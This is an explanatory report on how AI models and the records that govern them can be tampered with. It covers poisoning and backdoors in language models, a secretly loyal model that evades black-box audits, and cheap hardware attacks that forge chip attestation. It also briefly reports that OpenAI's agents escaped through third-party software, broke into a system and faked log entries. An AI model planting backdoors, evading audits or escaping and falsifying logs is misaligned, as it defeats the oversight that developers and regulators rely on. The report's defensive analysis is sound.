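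Banerjee and Aarne regard training data as the main entry point for attackers. An outsider can put text on the web but can't be sure that the developer will collect it, that it will pass the filters or that the model will learn the intended behaviour. Post-training data are mostly private, so an attacker usually needs an insider. But an insider can study the filters first, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet these data less carefully because they think of poisoning as an outside threat.

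Human ratings are a partial exception, since some developers also train models on ratings from ordinary users. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which about 5% of the ratings had to be false to plant a phrase that switched off a model's refusals. In another study, which used a simpler method of training on ratings, 0.5% was enough to cause harmful behaviour.

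Even junior staff may be able to access the training code. Reese and colleagues mention a Chinese news report, relayed by Reuters, that an intern at the technology company ByteDance sabotaged a model's training by changing code, though few details are public.

An update can also activate a backdoor that is already in the model. Companies give their models standing instructions, which the models read before every conversation. If someone added the backdoor's trigger to these instructions, the hidden behaviour could appear for every user at once, even though the weights had not changed since the last test.

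### The 250-document study

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be a huge amount of text, so poisoning seemed to become less practical as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

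Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The documents were meant to plant a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

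The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000, for one with 13 billion.

The researchers found the same pattern in post-training when they tested a more dangerous behaviour. They trained an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

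Banerjee and Aarne take the study to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size. That may be true, but Souly and colleagues tested no model with more than 13 billion weights. They also didn't test whether their gibberish backdoor survives post-training, which every commercial model goes through. They planted another backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor.

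Other evidence is mixed on whether planted behaviours survive later training. Reese and colleagues describe a study in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data. Three of the four planted behaviours lasted through post-training, but the one that bypassed refusals did not last as well. In the "sleeper agents" experiments by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), safety training failed to remove backdoors and sometimes taught the model to hide them better.

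Getting 250 documents into a dataset may be the easier part of an attack. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used public dataset.

According to Banerjee and Aarne, an attack of this kind has already worked on a major model. In 2025, they write, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that "hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild". The two accounts may be compatible, because a researcher's stunt is different from a hostile campaign. Reese and colleagues also ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack, but this is weak evidence because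 the detectors miss a lot.

### Software and stored files

Attackers can also reach a developer through software and model files that the developer gets from others. Reese and colleagues describe malicious files in a public model repository that ran an attacker's code on the computers of people who loaded them. The models only carried this code and had no hidden triggers, but code running on a developer's machine may be able to change the training data or the weights.

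Companies that host models are attractive targets because many developers depend on them. Researchers at the security company Wiz found weaknesses in an AI platform run by the software company SAP that exposed its customers' private files. They also gained access to public and private models on Hugging Face, and an attacker with the same access could have altered them. Wiz's intrusions were friendly, unlike the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Those agents had escaped through a service that supplied third-party software, so third-party software was a weak point at OpenAI too.

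Attackers can also introduce flaws into code through coding assistants. Reese and colleagues describe an attack in which tampered configuration files, of a type that programmers share publicly, cause an assistant to write insecure code. AI companies use such assistants, so one altered file could eventually affect the code that trains the next model.

### What auditors can find

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether an auditor could discover a model's loyalty by questioning it. They trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5, the largest with 32 billion weights, to favour a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger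 it, and in at most one of 100 similar conversations about other politicians. This is much narrower than the loyalty that Banerjee and Aarne fear, since it needs a specific situation and the model makes no plans of its own.

The researchers then audited the models with five techniques, such as asking directly about hidden loyalties or writing the start of the model's answer for it. When the auditor didn't know which politician the model favoured, the detection rate was 0%, even if the auditor knew what sort of conversation would reveal the loyalty. Each rate is based on only 30 answers, but the result was zero for all 105 of these combinations of model, technique and prior knowledge. Knowing the politician's name raised the rate to at most 17%.

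Examining the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 random training conversations for how worrying they looked. When an eighth of the training data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three conversations with the highest rating was.

Random samples of this size would be useless against the attack in the 250-document study. If all documents were about the same length, a reviewer would have to sample more than 400,000 from the largest models' data to have an even chance of seeing a poisoned one. An attacker who wants complicated behaviour may have to plant far more than 250 documents, which would give the developer more to find. Training a model to have the loyalty took a training set of about 60,000 conversations, while a backdoor with a fixed phrase took fewer than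 1,000 examples on the same model.

TrojAI, the programme behind the report by Reese and colleagues, tried to find backdoors by analysing finished models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started it in 2020. Government testers built collections of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors without seeing the test models. Some detectors checked the weights for statistical oddities, which was fast but less accurate on large models. Others used *trigger inversion*, which searches for an input that would activate a backdoor. Trigger inversion takes much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach.

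The testers scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best score was above 0.9 in 15 of the 17 rounds for which Reese and colleagues list trigger-inversion results. The table gives a selection of results.

| Round | Type of model | Best AUC with trigger inversion |
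|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of a text | 0.95 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.86 |
| August 2023 | Moving through a simulated world | 1.00 |
| February 2024 | Spotting malicious network traffic | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models is limited evidence that detectors can find backdoors in general. The models had about seven billion weights, and each backdoor linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response and worked more than 95% of the time. One of the winning detectors, from Purdue University, searched for the planted response, which is possible when the response is always the same sentence. It would probably work less well on a backdoor that makes a model write slightly insecure code, because the code would be different each time.

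The testers also tried the best detectors from four teams, which had all scored perfectly, on 12 language models with less reliable backdoors. In the worst case, the detectors did about as well as guessing. Such backdoors had less effect in an earlier round with question-answering models, where they typically lowered detectors' scores by less than 0.05. An unreliable backdoor may still be enough for an attacker, since one that works a tenth of the time has a 96% chance of working at least once in 30 tries.

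False alarms are another problem, because clean models can learn accidental shortcuts that look like backdoors. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans". Suppose, with invented figures, that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of clean models. Fewer than 2% of the flagged models would have a backdoor, so a regulator could not reasonably ban every model the detector flags.

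If a detector finds a backdoor, no known method can guarantee its removal. TrojAI also left larger frontier models, reasoning models and AI agents mostly unexamined. Some newer test cases have triggers that would be very hard to guess. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), for example, includes a model that favours redistributing wealth only when a user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position.

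### Which rules fail

A test before release covers only a sample of a model's behaviour. If a trigger appears in one in a billion random prompts, an evaluator who tries a million has a 0.1% chance of finding it. Even if the evaluator reports accurate results, the certificate will still be wrong about what the model does for someone who knows the trigger.

If a backdoor was already in the model during the audit, proof that the company released the same model it tested won't expose it. The certificates that protected processors issue under Reuel and colleagues' scheme would still match.

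Rules that require developers to document their training data fail for a different reason. The documentation describes the data the developer meant to use. If someone changes a web page before the developer downloads it, or replaces a file in storage, the description no longer matches what the model learned from. Even an accurate description may be too general. An entry that names a public code site could cover millions of files, and an inspector couldn't tell from it that 250 of them were poisoned.

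A required safeguard can fail for a few people while working for everyone else. With a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted in Llama, most users would still get refusals, so neither complaints nor routine checks would alert the company. The problem is smaller if only one spy agency knows the backdoor's trigger than if somebody posts it online, as with a stolen copy of a model.

Tampering also complicates incident reporting and liability. Investigators may need to know whether a flaw was an attack or an accident, which is hard to determine because models can develop backdoor-like flaws, called natural trojans, without any attacker.

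### What each defence misses

A developer can keep signed records of where each piece of data came from and what happened to it. These records show whether someone has later replaced a file, and they help investigators trace a problem to its source. They don't reveal data that were already poisoned when the developer collected them, since a signature doesn't show that the contents are harmless.

The records should also cover text written by other AI models, which developers increasingly use for training. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which one model passed a trait to another through text that seemed unrelated to it. This worked only when both models came from the same base model, but developers often train a model on its own output or that of a closely related model.

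Access controls can require two people to approve any change to the data, the filters or the released model. This would stop an intern acting alone or an intruder with one stolen account. It wouldn't stop two people working together, an executive who can override the rule, or someone who tampers with public web pages that are later used as training data. A developer can also divide knowledge of the filters among several teams, so that no insider knows how to get past all of them, but this slows the work and leaves few people who understand the whole system.

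Comparing the stored weights with a known fingerprint, or hash, catches a swapped model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating the comparison while the model is in use, which seems worthwhile because it is simple and reliable. But a fingerprint only shows that the file hasn't changed since the fingerprint was taken, so a model that was backdoored during training will pass every time. The method also doesn't work well during training, because the weights change at every step. An auditor can't easily check a training run by repeating it either, because the same data and code normally produce slightly different weights.

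Filters that remove suspicious data have to be extremely accurate. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker who needs 250 documents to get through would have to plant 250,000, which would still be only about 0.0004% of the text in a hypothetical training set of 100 trillion tokens. This calculation assumes that the filter's success on one document is independent of its success on the others. But documents by the same attacker may be so similar that the filter catches nearly all of them or nearly none, so the attacker's chances depend heavily on whether they know how the filter works.

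Some poisoned data might get past any current filter. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another experiment, a model acquired a backdoor even though neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour appeared in its training data. A developer can plant known bad examples to check that its filter is still running, but this won't show whether the filter would catch a new method.

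Tests for triggers work best on short, fixed phrases, and much less well when the trigger is a situation. Because no test can rule out a hidden behaviour, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend that the operator treat the finished model as untrusted, limiting what it can do and monitoring its actions. Monitoring can catch a backdoor when somebody uses it, which a test before release can't. It will probably miss actions that look ordinary, such as writing code with slightly more security flaws than usual.

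They also suggest that governments buy models from several developers and have them check each other's work. That would help if someone had corrupted one company's systems, but less if someone had poisoned public data, because all the developers may have collected the same pages.

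## Tampering with the chips and records that prove compliance

Someone can deceive a regulator by falsifying a model's training records, without altering the model itself. Rules based on the amount of computation used in training are especially vulnerable to this. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications), and the developer then has extra duties. A 2023 American executive order also required developers to report training above a computation threshold, until a later order revoked it in January 2025. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check the figures companies report.

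### What a cloud provider can see

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which measure usage so that they can charge for it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies act as intermediaries between AI developers and the regulator, much as banks help the authorities find money launderers. Cloud providers would secure the buildings, networks and machines, keep records of who used which hardware, check that customers are doing what they declared, and enforce the rules by withholding chips.

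Suppose a developer asks to rent 20,000 connected chips. The provider checks the developer's identity and asks what the chips are for. An order of this size suggests a large training run, so the provider can refuse to start until the developer proves that it has notified the government. While the job runs, the provider measures power use and the traffic between machines, and compares them with patterns from known kinds of work. If the developer declared a weather simulation but the pattern looks like training, the provider asks for an explanation and can refer the case to the regulator.

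The provider can calculate an upper limit on the size of a training run without looking at the customer's code. If a customer has *N* chips for *t* seconds, and each performs at most *R* operations per second, the customer can't have used more than *N·R·t* operations. If *R* is 10¹⁵, roughly the top speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, 5,000 chips rented for 30 days could perform up to 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU threshold. But chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of top speed, the total would be about 5 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. The provider can therefore tell from the bill only that a reportable run was possible, and needs more detailed records to tell whether one happened.

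Heim and colleagues assess how easily a customer could falsify each kind of record.

| Record | Does the provider already collect it? | Could the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Much of it |
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes | Hardly, or not at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | By disguising the job, probably at some cost in speed |
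| Activity inside each machine | Some providers do | By disguising the job, probably at some cost in speed |
| Code and data | No, by design | The provider normally can't see it |

Activity patterns are less reliable than bills. Programs that recognise AI workloads have reached 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody in those studies was trying to disguise their workloads. Heim and colleagues think even a 5% error rate may be too high in practice, because a provider could report innocent customers.

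A developer can also mislead the regulator without falsifying any usage record. If it rents 5,000 chips for 20 days from each of four providers, each provider calculates an upper limit of 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, but all the chips together could perform 3.5 × 10²⁵. The developer wouldn't need to connect the four data centres, because it could move the partly trained model from one to the next. Providers could catch this by adding up each customer's use across all providers, but they would have to know that the four customers were the same company, and customers can falsify their identity more easily than anything else in the table.

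An intruder or a dishonest employee at the provider could do more, such as changing the hours on a bill or deleting a job altogether. Heim and colleagues expect good security at both the provider and the customer to stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. Some large developers run their own data centres. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to them, but these developers would then be writing the records themselves while having an interest in their contents.

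Electricity use is one way to check from outside whether a developer is hiding a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the example of BLOOM, an open model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. Frontier training uses far more. The electricity company has its own meter, so a developer hiding a run would have to deceive that company too. However, power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from other computing, such as a climate simulation, and no published study measures how often the method would raise a false alarm.

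### How a chip can prove what it is running

If the regulator doesn't trust the company's records, it might get the information from the chips themselves through *attestation*, which relies on a protected area of a processor called a *trusted execution environment* (TEE). *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that a TEE lets one company run the chip, another secure it, and a third control the data. A cloud customer can therefore use someone else's computer without letting its owner see the work. Attestation has four steps.

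1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip and keeps a record of the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of the software that it loads. Engineers call this hash a *measurement*.
3. A verifier, such as a regulator's server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number and the measurement. Because the number is new each time, nobody can pass off an old report as a current one.
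4. The verifier checks the signature with the public key, and compares the measurement with that of the approved software.

If every step works, the verifier knows that a genuine chip has loaded the approved software, even though someone else owns the machine. A developer could then prove, for example, that it ran a certain safety test and got a certain result, without revealing the model's weights.

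Attestation covers only the chips that an owner declares. A company could provide honest reports for 10,000 chips while training a secret model on another 5,000, so a regulator would also need a register of chips or inspectors who can count them. Scale also limits attestation, because frontier training uses thousands of chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that protected computing on AI chips didn't yet support jobs spread over several chips, though Nvidia planned to add this.

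The next table shows how the chain from key to verifier can break.

| Link | What can go wrong | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|
| Key in the chip | Someone extracts it | Valid reports from any machine that the thief chooses |
| Measurement | The start-up software has a flaw | The approved measurement, although someone has changed the software |
| Design and manufacture | Someone plants a weakness before the chip is sold | Valid but unreliable reports from a whole production run |
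| Verifier | Someone edits its list of approved software | A pass for software that should fail |

A software update can often fix the second and fourth of these. The others are harder to fix because the weakness is in the hardware. If mathematicians break the cryptographic method that a chip uses, that is also harder to fix, because the owner may have to replace the chip.

### Meters, location checks and licences

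Most proposals for on-chip controls build on attestation. A **usage meter** would count a chip's operations and include the total in a signed report. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they are accessible through the chip's firmware. These counters might be good enough for cooperative companies. For companies that don't cooperate, engineers have proposed sealing a separate guard processor in with the AI chip to monitor everything going in and out.

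Another design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, so that a cheater would have to defeat many of them. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* doubts that blocks this small leave enough room for protection against physical attack. It also cites an estimate that fully implementing on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years and deploying them widely enough would take another four, which means a regulator would wait at least five and a half years.

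A **location check** relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go there and back, so a reply after *t* milliseconds proves that the chip is within 150*t* kilometres of the server. If a chip sold to a company in Singapore answers a server there within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometres, so it can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because the network might be congested.

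*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a few dozen such servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. A chip's owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. The weak point is the chip's key, because a computer in Singapore with a copy of it could answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen.

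A chip with a **licence** works at full speed only while it holds a recent, signed permission from an authority. In one version, an AI chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Licences could extend export controls beyond the sale, since the authority could stop renewing the licence of a smuggled chip. Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features already built into a processor, is a commercial precedent.

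*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table gives a selection.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, suspension of cloud accounts, export controls |
| Near term | Identity checks on cloud customers, location checks by software, a register of chips, attestation with existing commercial technology |
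| Needs research and development | Usage meters on chips, attestation strong enough for regulators, off-switches, licences that the chip enforces |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several parties have signed |

The ratings come from one author's review of published work, not from tests. Where the literature disagreed, the author chose the more cautious rating. None of the mechanisms in the first row requires a new kind of chip. The mechanisms that an international treaty would need most are largely in the third row. These may also get harder to introduce, because they depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and China is investing heavily to end its reliance on those companies.

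### What the 2025 attacks exposed

In October 2025, researchers showed that cheap equipment could break the TEEs that most of these plans rely on. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) reports that whole industries, including finance and defence contractors, depend on TEEs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. The manufacturers promise that data stay secret and unaltered even if an intruder has taken over the server's operating system. The attacks required physical access to the machine.

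| Attack | Researchers | Cost of equipment | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, University of Birmingham | Under €50 | Protected data on Intel servers; protected jobs on Intel and AMD servers were open to hidden changes |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue University | At most about $1,000 | Secrets in Intel's older SGX system, including the keys that sign reports |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue University | Under $1,000 | Keys from newer Intel and AMD systems; Nvidia's attestation also failed |

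The cost figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven itself. *Security Highlight* (2025), from the test equipment maker Keysight, gives a range of $50 to $1,000 that covers both Battering RAM and WireTap. The Hacker News (2025) reports that a dishonest cloud company, or an insider with brief access to a server, could use Battering RAM to undermine attestation and plant backdoors in protected workloads.

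TEE.fail matters most for AI. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that the researchers took keys from the server's main processor, not from Nvidia's chip. But Nvidia's attestation relies on the main processor, so anyone with its keys can run AI work unprotected while the attestation reports show that the protection is on. If a regulator required a developer to train only with approved software, the developer could use other software and the reports would still show compliance.

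The manufacturers didn't dispute the results. Intel said that its memory encryption wasn't meant to prevent attacks like the first two, and that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It added that a feature on its newer processors gives some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. TEE.fail then extended WireTap to those processors, but Intel didn't change its position in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix because it also considers physical attacks out of scope.

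This answer is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, because the bank worries mainly about remote hackers and the cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose. It serves a regulator poorly, because the manufacturers have excluded the case a regulator cares about, in which the company under inspection owns the servers, employs the guards and can open any machine.

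Intel advises anyone who relies on its attestation reports to find out how well the machines are physically protected, and says an owner can use the certificates it holds to show which machines it controls. A regulator would therefore still need to inspect buildings. A later flaw in AMD's system, called Fabricked, suggests that inspections wouldn't be enough either, because the attack exploits software that the cloud company already controls. Tom's Hardware reports that a malicious cloud company could use the flaw to read customers' protected data and forge attestation reports.

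A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on chips can also afford $1,000 of equipment to attack them. This casts doubt on a common assumption about who would attack a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* divides opponents into companies that want to avoid rules, well-funded groups and states, and expects the companies to look mostly for flaws in software. Fear of getting caught might stop a developer from attacking its chips, so the regulator's chances of noticing matter more than the cost of the attack.

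### Sealing the chip

With a *tamper-evident* design, opening a chip's enclosure leaves marks that an inspector can find later, though the design doesn't stop anyone from opening it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends this standard and compares it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which aims to detect cheating by states that it can't physically stop. States with specialised laboratories could probably alter a single chip whatever its design, but altering thousands would be implausibly expensive.

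That reasoning is sound for meters and licences, which a cheat would have to defeat on every chip. Suppose a developer has tampered with 1% of its 20,000 chips. If each inspection reliably finds the marks of tampering, inspecting a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of detecting at least one altered chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), so the developer would have to assume that it will get caught.

Inspections are less likely to catch key theft, because a thief might need to open only one server. If each of the 20,000 chips sat in its own server, the same inspection would have a 1.5% chance of finding the opened one. The thief could use the stolen key to sign reports for other machines. A verifier can limit the damage by keeping a register that links each key to one machine and place, and by investigating any key that appears to be in two places or to do more work than one machine could. The verifier would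 then be relying on the register as much as on the chip.

In a *tamper-responsive* design, sensors in the enclosure detect an intrusion, and the chip immediately erases its keys or permanently disables itself by blowing tiny fuses. Bank card terminals have long used similar protection, but they are small, produce little heat and exchange little data. An H100 gives off up to 700 watts of heat, which has to leave the enclosure through metal or flowing coolant, and sensors are harder to fit wherever a pipe or plate passes through the wall. Cooling systems also leak and clog, so technicians have to be able to repair them without setting off the sensors.

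Fast connections cause a similar problem. An H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes per second with neighboring chips, because training spreads each calculation over many chips. A guard processor that encrypts or checks this traffic must keep up with it, or the whole cluster slows down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says published research hasn't addressed how much performance would be lost. The guard processor's designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and think strong physical protection could take several years.

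False alarms are also expensive. If a sensor wrongly disables one chip in a thousand each year, an operator with 20,000 chips loses 20 a year and will want a way to reset them. But an attacker could also misuse any reset procedure.

### When the control itself is a weakness

Critics object that a switch that lets a government stop a chip could also let a hacker or a hostile government stop it. This dispute became public on 31 July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator referred to calls in the US Congress for tracking features on advanced chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor. A few days later, its chief security officer published a statement arguing that chips should never have built-in kill switches, because a single point of control would help hackers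 and damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found flaws.

Nvidia makes a good technical point against such controls, though it also has an obvious commercial reason to oppose them because it wants to sell chips in China. A licensing system depends on a secret signing key, and someone who stole it could issue valid licences to any number of smuggled chips. An attacker who keeps the licensing server offline for long enough can also stop lawful chips from working, perhaps including those in hospitals and power companies. Longer licences reduce this danger but weaken the control. With a 30-day licence, chips can keep working through an outage of a few weeks, but a smuggled chip can also work for up to 30 days before anyone can stop it.

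In response, supporters propose publishing the design of the security hardware, so that outsiders can look for flaws and confirm that it has no hidden functions. They also propose requiring approval from most or all of a group of governments before a chip accepts a restriction, so that no country could use the switch alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has worked this out in detail, and argues that better engineering probably could not overcome the political objection. A remote switch would give countries that make chips, above all the United States, power over those that buy them. The IAEA, by contrast, inspects nuclear plants with the consent of its member states and cannot switch them off.

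The objection applies much less to a location check, which only reports where a chip is. Nvidia drew a similar distinction in its statement, accepting optional software that the user controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone. But a smuggler could turn such software off. The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of both houses of Congress introduced in May 2025, would have required export-controlled chips to have location verification before being sold abroad, starting within six months of the bill becoming law. It would also have required exporters to tell the government about credible signs that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

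Six months is far too short for new hardware, so exporters would have to rely on software and the keys already in the chips. That might expose smugglers who resell chips in bulk, since they would have to defeat the check on every machine. It would be weaker against a determined state, and researchers have already extracted keys of this general kind from servers for less than $1,000.

### Keeping tests and logs honest

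AI companies usually run safety tests on their own machines and write the logs themselves. The simplest protection against tampering is for an outsider to keep some of the evidence. If an auditor keeps the test questions secret until the test, the developer can't train its model on them. If the developer also gives the auditor a hash of the model before the test, the auditor can detect whether a different model is swapped in later.

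The developer and the auditor may still not trust each other with the model and the test questions. In principle, the developer could load the weights into a trusted execution environment (TEE), the auditor could load the questions, and the chip would release only a signed score. This wouldn't rule out a backdoor, however. After the attacks of 2025, the auditor should also ask who has physical access to the machine. Running the test in a building that neither side controls would be safer.

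A log needs protection against later editing. The standard method links the entries, so that each one includes a hash of everything before it:

*hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ₋₁*, *entryₙ*)

Here *H* is the hash function. If someone alters the tenth entry, its hash changes, and so do all the hashes after it. The company could recompute the whole chain to hide the change, but not if it has already sent the latest hash to a regulator. An entry can therefore be changed without a trace only until the next hash is sent. If the company sends one every hour, an intruder who erases yesterday's break-in from the log will leave a mismatch with the regulator's copy. The hash doesn't reveal the log's contents, so the company can keep the log private unless there is an investigation.

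The chain can't show that an entry was true when it was written, or that every event was logged. For example, it would have preserved the log entries that OpenAI's agents faked in July. So the program that writes the log should run where neither the agents nor most employees can change it. Comparing logs from companies with different interests also helps. A developer that leaves a training run out of its own log would still have to account for the computing time on the cloud provider's bill.

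For training, researchers have proposed a more demanding check called *proof of training*. The developer regularly saves copies of the partly trained weights, along with a record of the data used between them. A verifier then repeats the training for a few randomly chosen intervals and checks whether each result is close enough to the next saved copy, which takes much less computation than repeating the whole run. A convincing false history would be difficult to invent, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the method as needing more research. The verifier also needs access to weights and data that the developer wants to keep secret, so one suggestion is to do the checking on a neutral cluster of chips that both sides trust.

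The most thorough audits would combine such methods with short-notice inspections, continuous monitoring and destructive testing of sample chips. The researchers who proposed such audits say this isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.

### The regulator as a target

All these checks collect information in one more place. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose that governments keep national registers of the most capable models, listing details such as size, training computation, hardware, security measures and test results. They also warn that such a register would be valuable to attackers. Hardware locations and the names of people with access to a model could help someone plan theft or sabotage, or threaten those people. Test results could show which models are best at dangerous tasks and how to get round their safeguards.

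Governments have sometimes failed to protect sensitive data. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that intruders had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, including many with access to classified information.

Giving a regulator a copy of a developer's secret always adds to the risk of a leak, even if the regulator's security is much better than the developer's. If the developer has a 5% chance of losing the secret in a given year, and the regulator independently has a 2% chance, sharing it raises the total risk to 6.9%. A break-in at the regulator could also expose every developer's secrets at once.

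McKernon and colleagues recommend collecting only what the register needs and restricting access to approved officials. The public could look up only whether a model is registered. These limits would protect the secrets, but the public part also needs protection from tampering, because McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration mainly by requiring businesses to use only registered models. Businesses could recognise these models by a digital certificate or an entry in the public database. Anyone who forged a certificate could sell an unregistered model, and anyone who deleted an entry could cut a lawful developer off from its customers.

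Regulators can often do their work with less sensitive information. A hash is enough to identify a model, so they rarely need to collect the weights, and officials could test a model on the developer's premises. For export controls, they may only need to know which country a chip is in, not the address of the building. It is harder to remove sensitive details from incident reports, because a useful report describes a weakness that others may not have fixed yet. OpenAI reported the Medicare break-in to a public inbox, which would be a bad place to send such a description. A regulator could accept a short notice first and collect the technical details later through a secure channel.

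## How much security is needed and how much exists

A law that requires "adequate" security doesn't specify which attackers a developer must keep out. Measures that stop a teenager with a stolen password may do nothing against an intelligence service. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) divides attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and proposes a security level for each, from SL1 to SL5.

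RAND's scale measures only how well a developer protects its weights against theft. It doesn't cover poisoned training data, disabled filters or other tampering, so a developer at a high level could still have logs that an intruder can easily edit.

### Attackers, methods and levels

RAND lists 38 methods, in nine groups, that could contribute to a theft. Only five are specific to AI. Banks would be familiar with many of the others, such as exploiting software flaws, tricking employees into revealing passwords, and tampering with a supplier's products. The list also includes bribery, extortion, armed break-in and military takeover. RAND included a method if it found evidence of successful real-world use, if most of the experts who commented considered it new but likely, or if several experts said they knew of secret cases.

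A developer has to defend against the whole range of attacks, because strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. If a researcher keeps a spare copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine, a thief can steal it without getting past the guards at the data centre. Even a very small opening can be enough. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a password storage company, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

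| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers | Two-step login, access logs, basic training for staff |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, guarded data centres, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A narrow software interface to the weights, approval by several people, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
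| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, occasional integrity tests of employees, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone on site, protection for executives, eight independent layers |

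Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL1 and SL2 mostly consist of ordinary good practice. SL2 doesn't cover dishonest employees, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. From SL3 upwards, a developer has to assume that the attacker may already be inside, or may know about a flaw that nobody else has found, so it lets fewer people and programs reach the weights. At SL4 it also builds the most important controls into hardware instead of relying on software. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

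### How RAND reached its judgements

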